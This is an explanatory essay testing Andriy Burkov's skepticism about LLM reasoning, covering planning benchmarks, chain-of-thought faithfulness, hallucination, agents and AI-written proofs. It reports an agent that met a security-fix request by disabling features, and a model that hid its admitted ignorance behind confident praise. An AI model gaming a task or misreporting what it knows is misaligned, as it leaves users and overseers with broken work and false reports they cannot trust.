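Planning researchers can test whether a model depends on familiar wording. Blocksworld, a close relative of Apple's block puzzle, comes with a formal description of the allowed actions, such as "stack" and "pick up". Researchers can replace every name in it with a meaningless one. The problem still has the same solutions, and a conventional planning program works just as well on it.

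In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, the first public version of o1, on ordinary and disguised Blocksworld problems. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems but only 52.8% of the disguised ones. A leaderboard showing only the first number would have suggested that o1-preview had mastered this kind of planning.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without reasoning training, the same 40 problems several times, replacing more of the names each time. It solved 67.5% with no names replaced, 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. It attempted every problem but produced more malformed or illegal actions as more names were replaced. The exact numbers are uncertain with only 40 problems, but only the vocabulary changed, so the drop is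 good evidence that this model relied on the original names.

Newer models depend on the names much less. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, some far larger than the usual tests. One Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks. They allowed no tools and checked every plan with a program. These are the numbers of problems solved, beside those of a leading conventional planner, which had 30 minutes per problem:

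| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

With the domains disguised, R1 lost about 41% of its successes, GPT-5 lost 26%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, lost only 6%. Familiarity could explain some of this result but not most of it. Gemini's chains of thought show that it often recognised a disguised domain from its structure, for instance identifying the box-pushing game Sokoban with every name changed. It did this in four of the eight domains, where it lost 7 of 104 successes. In the four it never recognised, it lost 7 of 141.

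This is probably the strongest controlled evidence against a strict reading of Burkov's first premise. The problems were new and the names were meaningless, yet the model did about as well as a specialist planning program. However, it used far more computation than the planner, which often needed only seconds on one processor. The result doesn't refute a looser reading of the premise, because planning puzzles in this formal language have been public for decades and developers could have trained on many of them.

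Performance also varies between models of the same period, so a company cannot safely assume that one will do well because another did. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results on an older public test set that includes disguised Blocksworld. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but reached 100% on three of the four tasks with the paper's method, which combines the model with a planning program.

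### A survey of failures

In February 2026, Song, Han and Goodman, in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), gathered the published failures into one survey. They separate informal reasoning, such as everyday judgement, from formal logic and from reasoning about the physical world. They also sort the failures into three types:

- Fundamental failures come from the design of LLMs and affect many tasks. One is the "reversal curse": a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A".
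- Application-specific limitations affect a particular field. The survey's examples include physics problems, on which o1 and o3-mini had notable difficulties.
- Robustness failures appear when a trivial change to a question changes the answer. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can be enough.

Robustness failures are the most relevant to Burkov, because a trivial change to a question shouldn't matter to someone who understands it. But the survey collects failures and leaves out most successes, so it can't show how often models fail. Many of its examples come from GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the newest models it discusses are mostly from the first generation of reasoning models, so these examples don't establish that the failures are fundamental. Its physics example is dated, given how well GPT-6 Astra did on unpublished calculations.

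Some simple failures have lasted longer. *BrainBench* (2026) covers common-sense questions with a catch. On questions that depend on an unstated physical fact, the average score was 40%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 73%. On questions involving negation and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on came last with 47%, while the much older and smaller GPT-4o Mini came first with 73%. All these percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably rests on about 15 answers and the ranking could easily change. Still, it is surprising that a model as strong as GPT-5.4 missed about half of the questions on negation and exceptions.

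*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports a similar weakness in nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They responded to how a problem looked rather than to what it required. None of them had extended reasoning switched on, so the result applies to the quick answers many users get and does not show whether a chain of thought would have corrected them.

### Whether the chain of thought explains the answer

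These studies mostly judge a model by its answers. Quanta Magazine describes several experiments that cast doubt on whether a chain of thought faithfully records how a model reached its answer. A faithful record would let a user spot a bad method even when the answer happened to be right. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that rows of dots could sometimes work in place of a chain of thought. Another team found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had little effect on their answers to maths questions.

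Kambhampati thinks the extra text helps a model retrieve something close to the answer from what it learned in training, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. Bubeck thinks "the model is reasoning like a human would", and cites as evidence the reasoning OpenAI released for a mathematical proof in 2026. That release was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with another model's help. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement for the best models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the raw text private.

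Burkov's account of the buffer partly fits these experiments, because extra text can steer the final answer without being an accurate record of the model's reasoning. But he thinks the buffer works because it contains useful facts and drafts, which is hard to reconcile with a model that does just as well after training on irrelevant text. The effect may differ between tasks, since dots probably couldn't replace the intermediate totals in every long sum.

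An answer can be correct even if the chain of thought is unfaithful. Gemini's plans passed an independent check, regardless of how it produced them. The problem is greater for Burkov's businesses, whose customers ask questions that no program can check. A model can write a convincing explanation for an answer it reached in some other way, so the businesses may not be able to tell from its written reasoning when a question is too hard for it.

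## What the models have done in use and in research

Users can also test directly whether a model recognises questions it lacks the knowledge to answer. Burkov did this in early 2025 with o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and later described the result on the Super Data Science Podcast. Burkov asked the model whether *The Hundred-Page Language Models Book* was good. The book had just come out, and Burkov was sure that the model's training data ended before then. In its chain of thought, o3-mini wrote that the book was probably new, that the model knew little about it, and that the author had a great reputation. Its answer then stated that experts and readers praised the book, without saying that this was a guess.

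This resembles a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. The praise was roughly true, since Krohn said the book had received rave reviews, but the model had no grounds for it.

One case shows that this can happen but not how often, and Burkov picked a question likely to cause it. The case also supports his explanation, that LLMs cannot detect when a subject was missing from their training data, less well than it first appears, because o3-mini wrote that it knew little about the book. If that text reflects the model's internal process, the model detected the gap and then left the warning out of its answer. That would be a different fault, and probably easier to fix with training.

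OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The newer model didn't get more questions right, but it declined about two-thirds of the questions it didn't answer correctly, while o4-mini declined almost none of them.

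Burkov had said of attempts to train models to admit ignorance that "it doesn't work this way", but judging by these numbers, it partly works. A business still cannot rely on a model's confident answers, or on its refusals to answer, when it gets a quarter of the questions wrong. Burkov's own solution at TalentNeuron was a chatbot that used predefined templates for its replies, so no LLM wrote the output.

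### Errors that accumulate

In current usage, an agent is an LLM that calls software tools over many steps to complete a task. Before the March 2025 interview, Burkov told Krohn by email that agents "won't fly". Nvidia's Jensen Huang had just called 2025 the year of AI agents, and Burkov replied that Huang had GPUs to sell.

Part of Burkov's case is the arithmetic that applied to the fifteen placeholders at TalentNeuron. If an agent leaves an error in a share *e* of its steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting through *n* steps without one is (1 − *e*)^*n*. When 15% of steps go wrong at first, the result depends heavily on how many errors the agent repairs:

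| Errors the agent repairs | Error left per step | Success over 3 steps | Success over 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 61% | 9% |
| Half | 7.5% | 79% | 31% |
| Nine in ten | 1.5% | 96% | 80% |

Burkov expects the first row, because he thinks an agent that has made a mistake will not detect it. Early research supported this. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review their own answers without outside information, and accuracy usually stayed the same or fell.

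Agents, however, can get outside information by running code and reading the error messages. In the trials by Khan and colleagues, o4-mini corrected its river-crossing plan this way, but the older GPT-4o did not. So Burkov's assumption was reasonable for the models of 2024, and it still holds for tasks where nothing in the environment reveals an error.

An agent can also pass its check and still do the wrong thing. In October 2026 Willison described a game-development team that let Anthropic's models work with very little supervision, apparently successfully. When the team asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to apply fixes from a security review, everything stopped working. Astra had secured the insecure features by switching them off and marking them to be turned on again later. This is one team's anecdote, but checking each step more carefully would not have helped, because each step followed a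 bad plan.

### Thousands of agents at once

Burkov, whose doctorate at Laval was on multi-agent systems, also objects that such systems are hard to debug. To find a fault in ordinary software, an engineer pauses the program and steps through it one command at a time, watching the values change. With 25 agents, the other 24 keep running while the engineer examines one. If each agent is an LLM, the engineer also finds nothing readable inside it. Burkov would want full control over every agent, with a fixed schedule and a message format that engineers could inspect for anything abnormal.

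In September 2026 OpenAI did nearly the opposite. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents working at the same time on a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to other groups. After 88 hours and 2.7 million messages, the agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof.

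Nobody could have debugged 10,000 agents in Burkov's sense, but the search did not require it. Different groups tried different approaches, so a group that went wrong wasted computation without affecting the others' work, and Lean would have rejected a faulty proof at the end. The error arithmetic above assumes a single chain in which every step must succeed, whereas a search needs only one success and a way to recognise it.

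This method is expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". It also doesn't transfer easily to the businesses Burkov was advising. An agent that changes salary records has no equivalent of Lean to check its work, and its mistakes take effect at once.

### The forecasts about agents

Burkov thought an agent that compiled a news digest from the web would work, but expected agents to fail in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a company's internal network with old software, outdated documents and private code. Burkov predicted that agents sent to find and fix problems there would "break their teeth quite fast".

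Burkov also put the success rate of Devin, Cognition's coding agent, at 25%. That figure is hard to trace. Cognition reported 13.86% on SWE-bench at Devin's launch in March 2024, and three engineers at the research lab Answer.AI counted three clear successes in 20 tasks in January 2025. Cognition had tested Devin on a random 25% of the benchmark's problems, so Burkov or an intermediate source may have mistaken the sample size for the success rate, though this is only a guess. Both published results were below 25%, so Burkov was not exaggerating the weakness of early agents.

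The best recent comparison comes from inside OpenAI. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

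Tasks that take several hours have many steps, and much of this work presumably involves private code and tools, so it is closer to Burkov's internal network than to a web search. Agents that finish nearly half of such tasks have done better than he forecast. However, OpenAI can train its models on its own systems, which most customers cannot do, and its researchers choose which tasks to hand over.

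The remaining failures matter to a buyer because, at 46%, someone still has to check every result, and whether the agent saves time depends on how long checking takes. The gap between 79% and 25% fits Burkov's warning that success on one kind of task is a poor guide to success on another. It does not confirm Burkov's explanation, because serving code may be harder than monitoring.

### An 80-year-old problem in geometry

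Burkov's strongest claim is that "an LLM cannot do anything that wasn't in the training data", but Burkov allows that a model may carry a known method from one field into another. Mathematics is a good test of this claim because an open problem has no published solution to copy.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid gives *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*), where *C* is a constant. The term *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, there are arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs,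 for some fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős's construction treats each grid point as a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The square of the distance between two points is then a sum of two squares. Some numbers are such sums in several ways, as 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so many pairs of points share the same distance. The new proof extends this idea:

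1. Replace the numbers *a* + *bi* with a richer number system, whose members behave like points in a space of many dimensions.
2. Choose the system so that it contains a great many numbers of size exactly 1 in every coordinate.
3. Take all the system's points within a bounded region. Adding one of those special numbers to a point gives another point exactly one unit away in each coordinate.
4. Keep a single coordinate, which places the points on a plane. No two of them land on the same spot, and the unit distances survive.
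5. Repeat with systems of more and more dimensions. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of points by a fixed power.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, found most of these ideas in earlier work. Number theorists already knew how to build an infinite sequence of suitable number systems, and an argument like the one that supplies the special numbers had appeared in a different problem. Letting the number of dimensions grow was new. Sawin explains that a person might not try it because every fixed number system gives the same result as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help. Jacob Tsimerman had thought of this step while looking for a counterexample, but found it too daunting to pursue.

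Checking the proof in Lean also shows how much of it rests on older theory. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that the Lean translation runs to 14,831 lines and assumes only two earlier results, both from the established theory behind those number systems.

The nine disagree about how original the proof is. Arul Shankar thinks it demonstrates that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation, but suspects that an expert could have found it with a few short hints, beginning with "look for a counterexample". Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right specialists would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long on the problem as they spent reading the model's proof, but nobody had a reason to bring them together. Wood also warns that one success doesn't show how often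 models have produced false proofs, and OpenAI found this proof while trying its model on a collection of Erdős's problems.

Taken literally, Burkov's claim is false, since the disproof was not in anyone's data. The qualified claim is consistent with the disproof, which largely applies number theory to geometry, but it rules out much less. Mathematicians also make discoveries by applying methods from one field to another, and Noga Alon points out that many excellent researchers had tried this problem and failed.

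### A proof that something is impossible

Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture, because a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. The November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP are therefore a harder test of Burkov's views.

VP ≠ VNP is a statement about how much arithmetic certain calculations need. For a square table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both have far more terms, about 2.4 × 10^18 for a table with 20 rows. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant of such a table in only a few thousand operations. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and researchers had been trying since the late 1970s to prove that none exists.

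On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a theorem about the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem says that, over ordinary numbers, no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of the table's size. Both proofs come with Lean versions. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

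The proof has to exclude every possible shortcut, including ones nobody has thought of, so the models could not have succeeded by finding a lucky example. That makes the result much harder to describe as a search through known constructions, but it doesn't establish that the proofs needed a new method. The geometry problem had also resisted experts for decades, and its solution turned out to consist mostly of known parts. Lean confirms that each step follows from the ones before it, but specialists have to trace the ideas through the literature to find out which are new. In May, Gowers predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians could not dismiss as easier than expected, and VP ≠ VNP is a strong candidate for such a problem.

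### Who had the idea first

The Navier–Stokes proof shows how difficult that tracing can be. The open question was whether a smooth flow can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American notes that this solves the prize problem as written, though some experts may regard the force as a loophole. Terence Tao wrote in a November post that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had released a heavily AI-assisted proof on the 20th that needs no force.

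Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related equations for most of a year, using both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Buckmaster says that OpenAI turned to the problem after hearing about their unpublished work, and that hardly anyone else was pursuing the version with an outside force. Scientific American also reports his allegation that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck would not say whether the model's training had involved user data, which might have included the pair's private drafts. Buckmaster does not claim to know that the drafts were used.

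OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort on 1 September. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, that it gave separate groups of agents every version of the problem, and that the two sides' proofs differ significantly. It says de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

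Even if everyone agreed about the dates, the idea could have come from several sources. Buckmaster credits the basic approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose published papers a model could have learned from or looked up. The rumour was also useful information. Willison suggests that knowing a solution exists may now be enough to start an expensive search for it, which is close to what Gowers means by a short hint. The agents may also have found the decisive steps themselves.

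The dispute supports Burkov's complaint about secret training data, which now extends beyond books and web pages to what customers type. But it also makes his strongest claim nearly impossible to test on such a result, because outsiders cannot establish what the model had already seen.

### Burkov in 2026

There is no known 2026 statement by Burkov that discusses these proofs or revises the forecast about agents. Burkov's newsletter, True Positive Weekly, continued to link to articles on both subjects, including one on how agents manage other agents and, according to Reletter's listing, one called "How AI could destroy mathematics". Other people wrote both articles, and the listings include no opinion from Burkov, so the links are not evidence of a change of mind.
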